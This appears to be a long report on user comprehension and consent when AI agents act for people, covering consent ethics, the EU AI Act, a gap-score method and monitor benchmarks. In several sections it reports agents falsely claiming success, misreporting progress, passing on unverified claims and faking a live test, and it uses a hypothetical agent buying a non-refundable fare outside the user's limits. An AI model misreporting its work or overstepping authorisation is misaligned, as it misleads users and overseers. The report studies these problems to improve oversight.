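### How much trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of what trial participants, or the parents of child participants, understood about the trials they had joined. Some of their pooled estimates were:

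| Component of consent | Share who understood it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Nature of the study | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

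An analysis of consent in clinical trials found no significant improvement in participants' understanding of any component over 30 years, despite many attempts to improve the consent process. It offers three possible explanations: trials became more complicated, researchers did not try hard enough, or the analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a change.

These averages combine studies with very different results. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of consent and others years later, so some of the low scores may reflect forgetting. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a stricter review of 14 studies that used published questionnaires, reports that the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96% across studies.

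People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 105 patients in Argentina in which 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026) compared three lengths of form. About 95% of participants felt well informed or very well informed, but the average score on 14 questions was 71%. People who read the medium-length form scored 79%, compared with 66% for the long form and 69% for the short one. Cutting text evidently helps only up to a point, and someone designing an approval prompt could easily cut too much.

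A more encouraging result comes from *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, another randomised trial from 2026, in which 86% of 884 participants answered at least five of seven questions correctly. Adding a video to the text made no difference. The high figure may reflect a simpler study, clearer text or easier questions. It also depends on the chosen pass mark of five, which a participant could reach while getting the most important question wrong.

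Ethicists disagree about what follows from the low scores. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that present practice is "ethically questionable, if not explicitly flawed". Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that full comprehension is an ideal, not a minimum condition of valid consent. On that view, researchers must explain a trial properly, but a participant's failure to understand everything doesn't automatically invalidate their consent.

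The trial figures are a reason not to require complete understanding from people who use agents. If many people who have talked to staff and signed a long form don't reach it, few people clicking "Allow" will. But a fare is much easier to understand than randomisation, so it seems reasonable to expect users to get a few simple facts right, even if they can't be expected to follow the whole task.

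### Whether the standard should rise with the stakes

In 1984 the ethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale for deciding whether a patient is competent to consent. For a safe and effective treatment, the patient need only be aware of what is happening and go along with it. To refuse a life-saving treatment, they should also appreciate the consequences and give reasons. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989), arguing that any test of competence has to balance respect for people's choices against protection from harm, and that protection deserves more weight as the possible harm grows.

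Critics such as Mark Wicclair objected that, under this proposal, a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although the facts they need to understand are the same in both cases. Critics also worry about paternalism. If doctors demand more understanding whenever a patient's choice looks dangerous, they can overrule choices they dislike while claiming only to have tested the patient's competence.

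Another objection is that dangerous decisions can be easy to understand and safe ones complicated. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and James Childress therefore hold that the required level of ability should depend on how difficult the decision is, while the amount of evidence that the person has that ability should rise with the risk.

Their version suits agents better. A £540 non-refundable fare is no harder to understand than a £5 non-refundable bus ticket, but a system should have better evidence that the user understands before it spends £540. For the bus ticket, it can reasonably take the user's word.

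Paternalism is also less of a concern here than in medicine, where a patient who fails a test of competence may lose the right to decide. A user who misunderstands a fare can get another explanation and then choose freely, even foolishly. An agent would be paternalistic, though, if it refused to buy the fare until the user gave a good reason for wanting it.

The odd difference between accepting and refusing makes some sense for agents. Stopping usually leaves the user's options open, so an agent should normally obey an instruction to stop without checking what the user understands. There are exceptions, such as stopping halfway through moving files, where the agent should at least tell the user what state things would be left in.

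"Stakes" may also be too crude a measure. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor (an average rating of 4.65 out of 5). They felt less strongly about it checking whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the stakes were higher. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people care most about actions that are irreversible and visible to others.

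The study had only one task of that kind, so it can't show which of the two properties mattered. The agent also only had to find and check the assignment files, which gave it less opportunity to do something final. The ratings record when students wanted to be asked, not how much they would need to understand before answering. Still, a payment the user can't get back is more like the email than the file check.

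### Waiver, withdrawal and changes of plan

Patients sometimes tell a doctor that they don't want the details and want the doctor to decide. Medical ethics generally allows this, as long as the patient knows that they could have had the information and roughly what kind of decision they are handing over. Handing over a decision therefore requires some understanding, though much less than making it would.

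The trip user asked for a refundable fare. If they had asked for the best fare under £600, "refundable or not", they would have waived any say over the refund terms, and the agent could have bought the non-refundable £540 fare without asking. A general setting that lets an agent act without approval is harder to interpret. Someone who switches it on because they are tired of approving web searches probably hasn't thought about refunds, so treating the setting as consent to losing £540 is hard to justify.

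Research participants can also withdraw at any time. In the figures from Tam and colleagues, participants understood this right better than any other component of informed consent, but they may not know what happens after they withdraw. In a study of a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, included in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, only 44% of participants understood the consequences of withdrawing. Users can likewise misunderstand what an agent's stop button does. The trip user can stop the agent at any time, but after the payment, stopping it only prevents further purchases.

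Consent may also need renewing when the plan changes. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in a worse state and operated on that one instead. The operation went well, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that he had needed her consent, since there was no emergency. US rules similarly require researchers to promise in consent forms, where appropriate, that they will tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue.

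The agent in the trip example behaved rather like the surgeon. It had permission for one thing, found that circumstances had changed, and did something else while the user was away. Its choice might have been sensible if every other fare was over £600. Pochampally and colleagues found that students objected when an agent acted without showing them first, even when they rated the result as successful. The researchers call this "delegation regret", which is regret that an agent went beyond what the user would have authorised.

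Not every change needs new consent. If the agent had switched to a different booking site with the same fare and terms, asking would have been pointless. The sold-out fare is different because refundability was one of the user's conditions. An agent could avoid a later interruption by asking at the start what it should do if no refundable fare is available, but this works only for changes that someone thinks of in advance.

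### The case against demanding understanding

People delegate tasks so that they don't have to follow the details. Someone who hires a travel agent doesn't expect to learn how airlines price their seats, and would be annoyed if the agent tested them on it. If users have to understand everything an AI agent does, they might as well do the task themselves. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of the use of coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

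This objection also has a moral side. Choosing to trust someone is a legitimate way to make a decision, and insisting that people understand more than they want to can be disrespectful. Spending limits, cancellation periods and a company's duty to pay for its agent's mistakes can protect users even when they aren't watching the agent. Demanding understanding could make users worse off if a company then used their approval to blame them for whatever went wrong. Passi and Singh warn of this risk and argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for overseeing them.

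These are good reasons not to make users follow the search for a fare, but they don't show that a user can authorise a purchase without knowing what it is. The user sets limits when delegating, in this case a refundable trip for under £600, and can't enforce them without knowing when the agent has crossed them. As Passi and Singh put it, a pause button is no help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. Customers would expect a human travel agent with the same instructions to phone before buying a non-refundable ticket, and few would find the call insulting.

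The user needs to know what they have authorised and what they won't be able to undo. This requires much less understanding than following the task, and it suits the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study, who wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. Other protections can further reduce how much the user needs to understand. If every fare came with a free 24-hour cancellation period, a mistaken approval would matter less and the agent could ask less often.

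Deciding what a user must understand is difficult when they never set a clear limit. Someone who asks for "a cheap trip" hasn't said whether they would accept a flight at five in the morning, and may not know until they see one. The agent then has to guess which facts matter to them, and will sometimes guess wrong.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

European law has a standard of its own for people who supervise AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable the people assigned to this job, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things:

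- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This resembles the sliding scale, but it applies to the measures, not directly to the overseer's understanding. The article requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but it doesn't require anyone to check that they do. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

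Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people for loans, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define an agent. An agent's obligations depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that books an ordinary trip normally isn't.

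The article doesn't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, was a delay in preparing the technical standards companies would use to comply. Systems on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

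### What the trip user must know before payment

Neither consent theory nor the AI Act supplies a ready-made list for someone booking a trip. But the argument so far suggests a short one. Before the agent pays, the user needs to know that:

- the agent has not bought anything yet, and approving will spend £540 of their money;
- the refundable fare they asked for has sold out, and this one is non-refundable;
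- if their boss refuses the trip, they will lose the £540;
- they can still say no, wait or ask for another fare, but stopping the agent after payment won't get the money back;
- their approval covers this fare only, and not a hotel for the same dates.

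## Recording what the agent has done and what the user knows of it

A list of what the user must know is only useful if the system can identify which items they do know. To do that, it needs a record of the real state of the task, such as what the agent has bought, sent or deleted, and a second record that estimates what the user believes about each of those things. The system needs both because it detects a comprehension gap by comparing them.

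A trace is a rough record of what the agent has done, but it contains almost nothing about what the user knows of it. The entry for a £540 payment looks the same whether the user watched the payment go through or was at lunch. Rushby could compare a system's actions with the user's knowledge in advance, but for most of what an agent does, the comparison has to happen while the agent works.

Roboticists have been building robots that track what their human partners know for at least a decade. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) describes a robot that continually estimates whether its partners know the current plan, which actions are finished and which remain. If a wrong belief could disrupt the shared task, for instance because someone doesn't know they have to do something, the robot tells them. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks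 with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) works out which of a person's false beliefs would affect the task and corrects only those.

### Choosing what to record

An agent changes far more than anyone would want to track. A reasonable starting point is *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, which includes five questions that an agent's user needs answered:

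- **What can the agent do?** ChatGPT once plotted a chart from made-up data because its coding tool had no internet access, although the same product could browse the web. A user who knew only that it could browse would have expected real data.
- **What is it about to do?** An agent that manages storage might be about to delete old files that its user meant to review first.
- **What is it doing now?** A shopping agent may find that an item is out of stock, or that the cheapest shop won't deliver for a month, while the user can still step in.
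- **Were there any side effects or changes?** An agent booking a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better price.
- **Was the goal achieved?** A finished task may still fail to meet the user's requirements.

Bansal and colleagues wrote these as problems in communication, but they also work well as headings for a log because the user can get the answer to each one wrong. The user's own conditions belong in the record too. In the trip example these are "refundable" and "under £600", and if the record leaves out "refundable", the purchase looks like a success.

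### A procedure and a gap score

With those headings, a system could keep the two records as follows:

1. At the start, write down the user's conditions and what the agent has told them about its plan.
2. Log each change that could alter a decision the user has to make, along with the evidence that it happened.
3. Note whether the agent told the user about the change, where it told them, and whether they probably read it.
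4. Estimate the probability that the user's present belief about it is wrong.
5. Give it a weight for how much harm the user could suffer by acting on that wrong belief.
6. Multiply each weight by its probability, add up the results, and repeat whenever something changes or the user receives a message.

The third step needs care because the user may not take in every message the agent sends. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that runs someone's social media accounts and reports every draft, schedule change and trend. The user gets dozens of updates and misses the one saying that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. A log that marked every update as "told" would wrongly record that the user knew about the overlap.

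The last step gives a gap score:

`gap score = (w1 × p1) + (w2 × p2) + ... + (wn × pn)`

Here `w` is the weight of an entry, `p` is the probability that the user is wrong about it, and `n` is the number of entries. Suppose the trip also includes a hotel, which the agent hasn't booked yet, and the user has just come back to the screen. With weights from 0 to 10, the table might look like this:

| Question | Real state | What the user has seen | Chance they are wrong | Weight | Product |
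|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do | It can pay without asking | A settings page, weeks ago | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| About to do | Pay for a hotel on the same dates | The plan, at the start | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Doing now | Comparing hotels | A status line, on screen now | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Achieved | It has bought a fare for £540 | Nothing, unless they open the trace | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Changed | The fare is non-refundable | Nothing, unless they open the trace | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 |
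| Changed | It searched three booking sites | Nothing, unless they open the trace | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0 |

The total is 21.1. The three booking sites add nothing to it, because that entry has a weight of 0.

The formula is an illustration. All the numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has shown that a score like this predicts real misunderstandings. The formula also has flaws that better numbers wouldn't fix.

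Suppose the agent now says, "I have already booked it, for £540." The chance that the user is wrong about the purchase might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the total to 14.7. But their mistake about refunds becomes more dangerous, because it now concerns a fare they know they have. A simple sum can't account for this, because how much one false belief matters depends on what else the user believes.

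The total also depends on how finely someone divides the facts. Listing "the fare is non-refundable" and "the user will lose £540 if their boss refuses" as separate entries would count much the same mistake twice. A hundred trivial entries, each contributing 0.2, would add up to 20 and outweigh the refund. Looking at the largest single product as well as the total would help with this, but a change that nobody logged would still contribute zero, however serious it is.

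A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent's model of a person record each inference's evidence, uncertainty and history. That seems more useful than a probability alone, if only because a designer can check why the system inferred that the user knew something.

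### Finding the decisions that matter

The second step of the procedure assumes that the system can pick out the few consequential changes in a long task. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the AgentMonBench benchmark to test whether language models can do this in software projects. The models act as monitors, reading the material and pointing out decisions the user should check. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

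For the part called SpecGAP, the researchers took projects with detailed task documents and deleted a few requirements from each document, 484 in all. The code still follows the deleted requirements, so it contains choices that the remaining document doesn't settle, and the monitor has to find them. For example, a missing rule about how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking of AI models.

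For SilentSwap, the researchers left the document unchanged and altered five behaviours in the code of each project. One change makes a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. The project's existing tests still pass, so nothing looks broken. The researchers wrote a separate test for each change to confirm that it altered the documented behaviour.

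The third part, FeedbackTrace, uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents from a collection called SWE-chat. Nobody planted anything in these sessions, so the researchers used the user's later reactions to establish which decision the user would have wanted to check. They looked for moments when a user corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement in response to what it had done. They traced each complaint back to the decision behind it and cut off the session just before the complaint.

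The monitor receives only the part of the session before the user's complaint. It has to name the decision, explain its effect, identify what the user should confirm and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The people writing the answers could use the complaint to locate the decision, but they couldn't cite it as evidence because the monitor doesn't have it. A second round of human review agreed with the first on 93 of the 100 sessions.

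Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with what they call an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. A program builds this graph by fixed rules, without a language model. It combines each request in a session with the actions and replies that followed, groups these by task and links the groups. Every item keeps a reference to its source, so the monitor can trace a claim to the original message or tool result.

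All the scores run from 0 to 1, and the ranges below cover the eight models:

| Part | What the score measures | Original material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements without reporting wrong ones | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap between the code the monitor picked out and the code that changed | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Match with the decision behind the user's complaint | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

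In FeedbackTrace, a monitor gets 1 for an answer that could replace the reference answer, 0.5 for an incomplete answer that identifies the same decision or a necessary part of it, and 0 otherwise. The overall figures are therefore not percentages of decisions found, since a monitor could score 0.5 by describing half the decisions fully and missing the rest, or by describing all of them partially. Two other language models marked the answers, and Sun and colleagues averaged their scores, which differed by about 0.1.

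The graph raised this score for seven of the eight models, but never by more than about 0.1. An audit of three models suggests why the gain was small. Whenever they failed on FeedbackTrace, the events they needed were already fully visible. They misjudged which events mattered, so a more complete log wouldn't have helped.

In the main test, monitors are also told that every session contains a decision worth raising, which a real monitor couldn't assume. Sun and colleagues ran a separate test that mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that had nothing to raise. Using the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with a decision worth raising but also 84% of those without one, so it would give users many needless warnings. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the sessions without one, but it also flagged only 54% of those with one, so it would miss nearly half of the sessions it should flag.

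These results may understate what current models can do, because all eight ran with reasoning switched off or set low. They may also overstate it, because FeedbackTrace, like Mittal and colleagues' survey, misses whatever users never noticed. FeedbackTrace tests only the record of what the agent has done, since it identifies decisions that users objected to but does not estimate what they believed beforehand.

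### Checking the record against the world

Copying the agent's reports of its own work would be the easiest way to fill the first record, but it would keep the method from detecting cases in which the agent itself has misled the user. If the agent wrongly reports that it has booked a refundable fare, and the user believes it, the two records match and the gap score for that entry is close to zero.

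Agents falsely report having done things often enough to matter. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents built on eight families of models handled simulated customers' requests. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs, judging by the final state of the database. False success, where an agent tells the customer that it has done something, such as issue a refund, but the database has no record of it, accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks.

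In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, it accounted for only 3%. The customer's access may have discouraged false reports from the agents, but Advani cautions that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause. On a different benchmark, which uses simulated personal apps and older models, agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they recorded an outcome.

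Agents also misreport where they are in a task. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents end every message to a simulated customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. The researchers worked out the right label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. For the models that did worst mid-task, most of the wrong labels at that point named a stage before the agent had changed anything. In the trip example, the agent would report that it was ready to book after it had already paid £540.

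Newer models make different mistakes. Once Wang and colleagues removed some extra formatting, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48.1% of the time at completion, when it tended to report that work remained. This error is safer for most purposes, but it could still lead a user to think they have time to change their mind. A wrong label misleads anyone relying on it, but it doesn't show that the model had lost track internally, since the model may have interpreted the labels differently from the researchers.

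*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic tracks false claims of completion in its published safety reports for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges in those reports that one model, Opus 5, can pass on claims from the agents working under it without verifying them. The paper cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

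Having a second language model read the transcript isn't a reliable substitute for checking. Advani tried five models as judges, with several different prompts. The best scored 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages swayed the judges, and false successes have them too. A simple classifier trained on the words in the transcripts reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It could help decide which runs to check first, but like the judges, it uses only the transcript and doesn't check the booking itself.

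The system should instead look at whatever the agent was supposed to change. It can retrieve the booking from the airline and read the fare conditions after a payment, or list the files after a deletion. A message that a single step succeeded doesn't establish that the whole task did. *RUIBench* (2026) found that coding agents controlling robots could carry out individual actions successfully and still fail the task, and that they made most of their false claims of completion without looking at the scene again. Telling them which actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in such a claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

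The record should say where each piece of evidence came from and when the agent obtained it, because a test that appears to check the outside world may not do so. In a case study by Sun and colleagues, a coding agent reported that its test of a live online service had passed, but the test had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

### Estimating what the user believes

The second record is harder to fill because nobody can look up a belief. The simplest evidence is what the user has had a chance to see. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, turn this into a method for language models. They keep the state of the world, `E`, apart from the user's belief, `B`, and connect them through what the user observes, `O`:

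`O_t = Ω(E_t, u)`

`B_t = Γ(B_{t−1}, O_t)`

The first line means that at time `t`, user `u` sees only part of the world, and the function `Ω` picks out that part. The second means that a set of rules, `Γ`, updates the user's old belief using only what they have just seen. When the refundable fare sells out, `E` changes. The user is away, so `O` contains nothing about the change and `B` stays as it was. The user still believes a refundable fare is available.

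This is meant to prevent what Qian and colleagues call perspective leakage, in which a model that knows the true state answers as if the user knew it too. An agent can easily make this mistake because the payment is in its context. It may write "the booking is confirmed" to someone who didn't know there was a booking.

On five sets of questions about what characters in stories believe and intend, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when asked directly and 95.6% with UserHarness. The best result for any single model was 95.94%. The problem is easier in these stories than with real users. A character who is in the room when someone moves an object generally knows where it is, but a user may not have read a message on their screen, or may have misunderstood it. The rules can establish what a user couldn't have known, but can only suggest what the user does know.

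A user's words and actions provide more evidence. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) infers a person's state of mind from both their behaviour and what the robot has told them. With an agent, the most revealing behaviour may be an instruction like "hold that until my boss agrees".

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when an instruction rests on a false belief and respond sensibly. Its benchmark has 390 invented cases about software, personal preferences, culture and education. In one example, a program fails with a missing-package error, and the user asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. An agent that follows the instruction will reinstall the package without fixing the error.

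The model receives the request, what the user has observed and up to ten turns of earlier interaction, but not the true state or the user's belief. It has to infer that belief and relevant facts about the user, and propose a solution. Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of prompting the model. In the separate condition, it does these tasks in independent calls, so nothing leads it to take the user's belief into account when it writes the solution. In the guided condition, it infers the belief first and uses it in the same answer. Another language model marks the answers against checklists, and it agreed with human markers on 83% to 87% of a sample.

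GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores across the four subjects, out of 100, were:

| Condition | Earlier turns | Inferring the belief | Solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 45.6 | 24.4 |
| Guided | 0 | 54.6 | 37.5 |
| Guided | 5 | 65.9 | 60.4 |
| Guided | 10 | 69.1 | 68.4 |

With no earlier turns, guidance raised this model's solution score by 13 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by almost 12. Most other comparisons also favoured guidance. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, gave a solution score of only 26, so extra reasoning doesn't explain the gain. It seems that models can often work out that a user is mistaken but still not use this when they act, unless prompted to. This is a practical reason to write down the second record and show it to the agent.

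The record has to be accurate, however. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the user's actual belief and background, the models' solutions generally improved. When the beliefs and backgrounds came from other cases, average performance fell below that of models given no such information. A system that confidently attributes the wrong belief to the user may therefore do worse than one that doesn't try to infer what the user believes.

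Ruan and colleagues also had software experts examine 100 real SWE-chat sessions, each more than eight turns long. In 47 sessions, the user's opening instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The agent followed the flawed instruction literally in 22 of these. In another 16, it asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem. It recognised the gap and acted on it in only nine. Not all 47 involved a false belief, since people also leave things out of instructions for other reasons, but the annotators linked 25 to the user's limited view of the project.

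Both parts of this work concern users' beliefs about a problem they bring to the agent. A comprehension gap can also concern what the agent did while the user was away, which BASIS doesn't test directly. Detecting such a gap should be easier in that the system has a log of what it showed the user, but it may be harder in that the agent would have to recognise that its own actions caused the misunderstanding.

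Either the agent or separate software could keep the second record, of what the user knows. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the model itself should track what its user knows and misunderstands, as a good teacher would, and adapt its explanations accordingly. They accept that this depends on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for one that deceives people. An agent could use a list of things the user hasn't noticed to hide a mistake as easily as to explain it. For consequential actions such as payments, it seems safer for software outside the agent to log what the user has seen and give the agent read-only access.

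## Signs of misunderstanding in what users do and say

A system can make only a first guess at what the user believes from a log of what appeared on the screen. It can then revise that guess using what the user types, clicks and ignores. The table lists eight kinds of behaviour it could look for, from the strongest evidence of a comprehension gap to the weakest. The order is a judgement about how well each behaviour would separate users who have a gap from those who don't.

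| Signal | Example from the trip | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that presupposes something false | "Hold that until my boss agrees", after the payment | Loose wording |
| Question about the state of the task | "What is it doing now?" | Impatience |
| Surprise at finished work | "Wait, you've booked it?" | Annoyance that the agent didn't ask |
| Order that contradicts an earlier one | Asks for a Sunday return after asking for Friday | A change of mind |
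| Repeated rework | Rejects three hotels in a row | Poor choices by the agent |
| Very fast approval | Allows a hotel payment within half a second | Has already read the details |
| Changed details never opened | Leaves the fare conditions closed | Learned the terms from the airline's email |
| Silence | Types nothing for an hour | Satisfaction, or lunch |

### What users say

Instructions like "hold that until my boss agrees" come first because a system can check their assumptions against the task record, without guessing at the user's mood or attention. The system lists the assumptions, looks up each one and identifies any that are false.

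The check fails if the system misjudges what the user's words refer to. If "that" meant the hotel, which the agent hasn't booked, the user in the trip example may have made no mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete whichever job on the computing cluster had the most similar name. A system that interpreted references this way would attribute false beliefs to users who don't hold them.

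The record may also be wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's work. In 11.56% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misread the code or the state of the system. When an instruction conflicts with the record, the system should check the booking again before deciding whether the user or the record is wrong.

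A user who asks "what is it doing now?" has noticed that they don't know, which is good evidence that they have lost track. Many other questions are ordinary requests for information. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) classified the prompts in the collection of coding sessions that Sun and colleagues used for FeedbackTrace. Apart from a catch-all "other" group, the most common purpose was to understand existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts.

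*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, gives a language model written rules for telling questions from objections. A request for information or an explanation doesn't count as pushback, but a question that challenges one of the agent's choices, or raises a case its answer doesn't cover, counts as a correction. The model has to consider what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, not tone alone. By the same reasoning, a user who asks "why this fare?" while the agent is comparing fares may be curious, but one who asks after the payment more likely expected a different fare.

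An agent can confuse a user further by mistaking a question for an instruction. Tang and colleagues found agents that treated a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. Similarly, if a user asked "why this fare?" and the agent responded by rebooking, the user would have a second purchase to understand.

A user's surprise at finished work is evidence of what they believed just before they saw it. When Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students use an agent to plan a two-day schedule, eight mentioned being surprised that it had also saved a file to their folder. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file, but by then the students knew about it. Similarly, the trip user who exclaims "you've booked it?" has just learned about the purchase, but the exclamation doesn't show what they still believe about the refund.

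Surprise can also come from a user who understands what the agent did but objects to it, which is why Pochampally and colleagues distinguish delegation regret from automation surprise. After the email task, all 20 students commented that the agent had sent the message without asking. One of them had told it to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review first, so an explanation of what the agent had done would not have helped.

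An order that contradicts an earlier one may mean that the user has forgotten the first order or thinks the agent never carried it out. It may equally mean that they have changed their mind. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by type of user. "Mind changers", who change the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. The wording sometimes distinguishes a change of mind from forgetting. If the user earlier asked for Friday, "Actually, make it Sunday" suggests that they remember doing so, while "Sunday, as I said before" suggests that they have forgotten.

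### Why repeated corrections are weak evidence

Repeated corrections are not much use on their own as a sign of misunderstanding, because they are so common. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent in detail while keeping the same goal. These users may well understand the work better than users who accept everything.

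Much of the rework is the agent's fault. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated in 38.33%, misread the developer's intention in 26.95%, and produced faulty code in 17.82%. Some episodes count in more than one category. In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intention, the developer had left something important out of the request. Some of these developers may have wrongly assumed that the agent knew what they wanted, but others may not have thought about the missing detail until they saw the result.

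*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted "repairs", in which a user corrects a misunderstanding, and "reformulations", in which a user restates a request that didn't work. Averaged across two collections of chatbot conversations, 18% of users' turns were repairs and 5% were reformulations. When a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people correct chatbots so often largely because of how chatbots respond.

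A user's corrections are stronger evidence of misunderstanding when they can't help. Some participants in Shome and colleagues' study kept rewording their requests to an agent that had frozen. If a system detects that the agent has stopped, it can treat a third version of the same request as good evidence that the user doesn't realize this.

A language model that looks for these signals may also report objections that nobody made. The first pass by Tang and colleagues produced 29,896 possible episodes, and a second check removed 46% of them. The model had repeatedly recorded an episode because it classified the agent's action as wrong, even though the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A confusion detector could similarly label users as confused because the situation seems likely to confuse them, even if they show no sign of it.

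### Approving without reading

A payment prompt takes several seconds to read, so a user who clicks "Allow" after half a second almost certainly hasn't read it. They may still understand the payment if they saw the same details in the trace or recognised a routine request. Fast approval is therefore only indirect evidence of a false belief.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind of inattention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

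Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (Anthropic reported 93% in its engineering post on auto mode), but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

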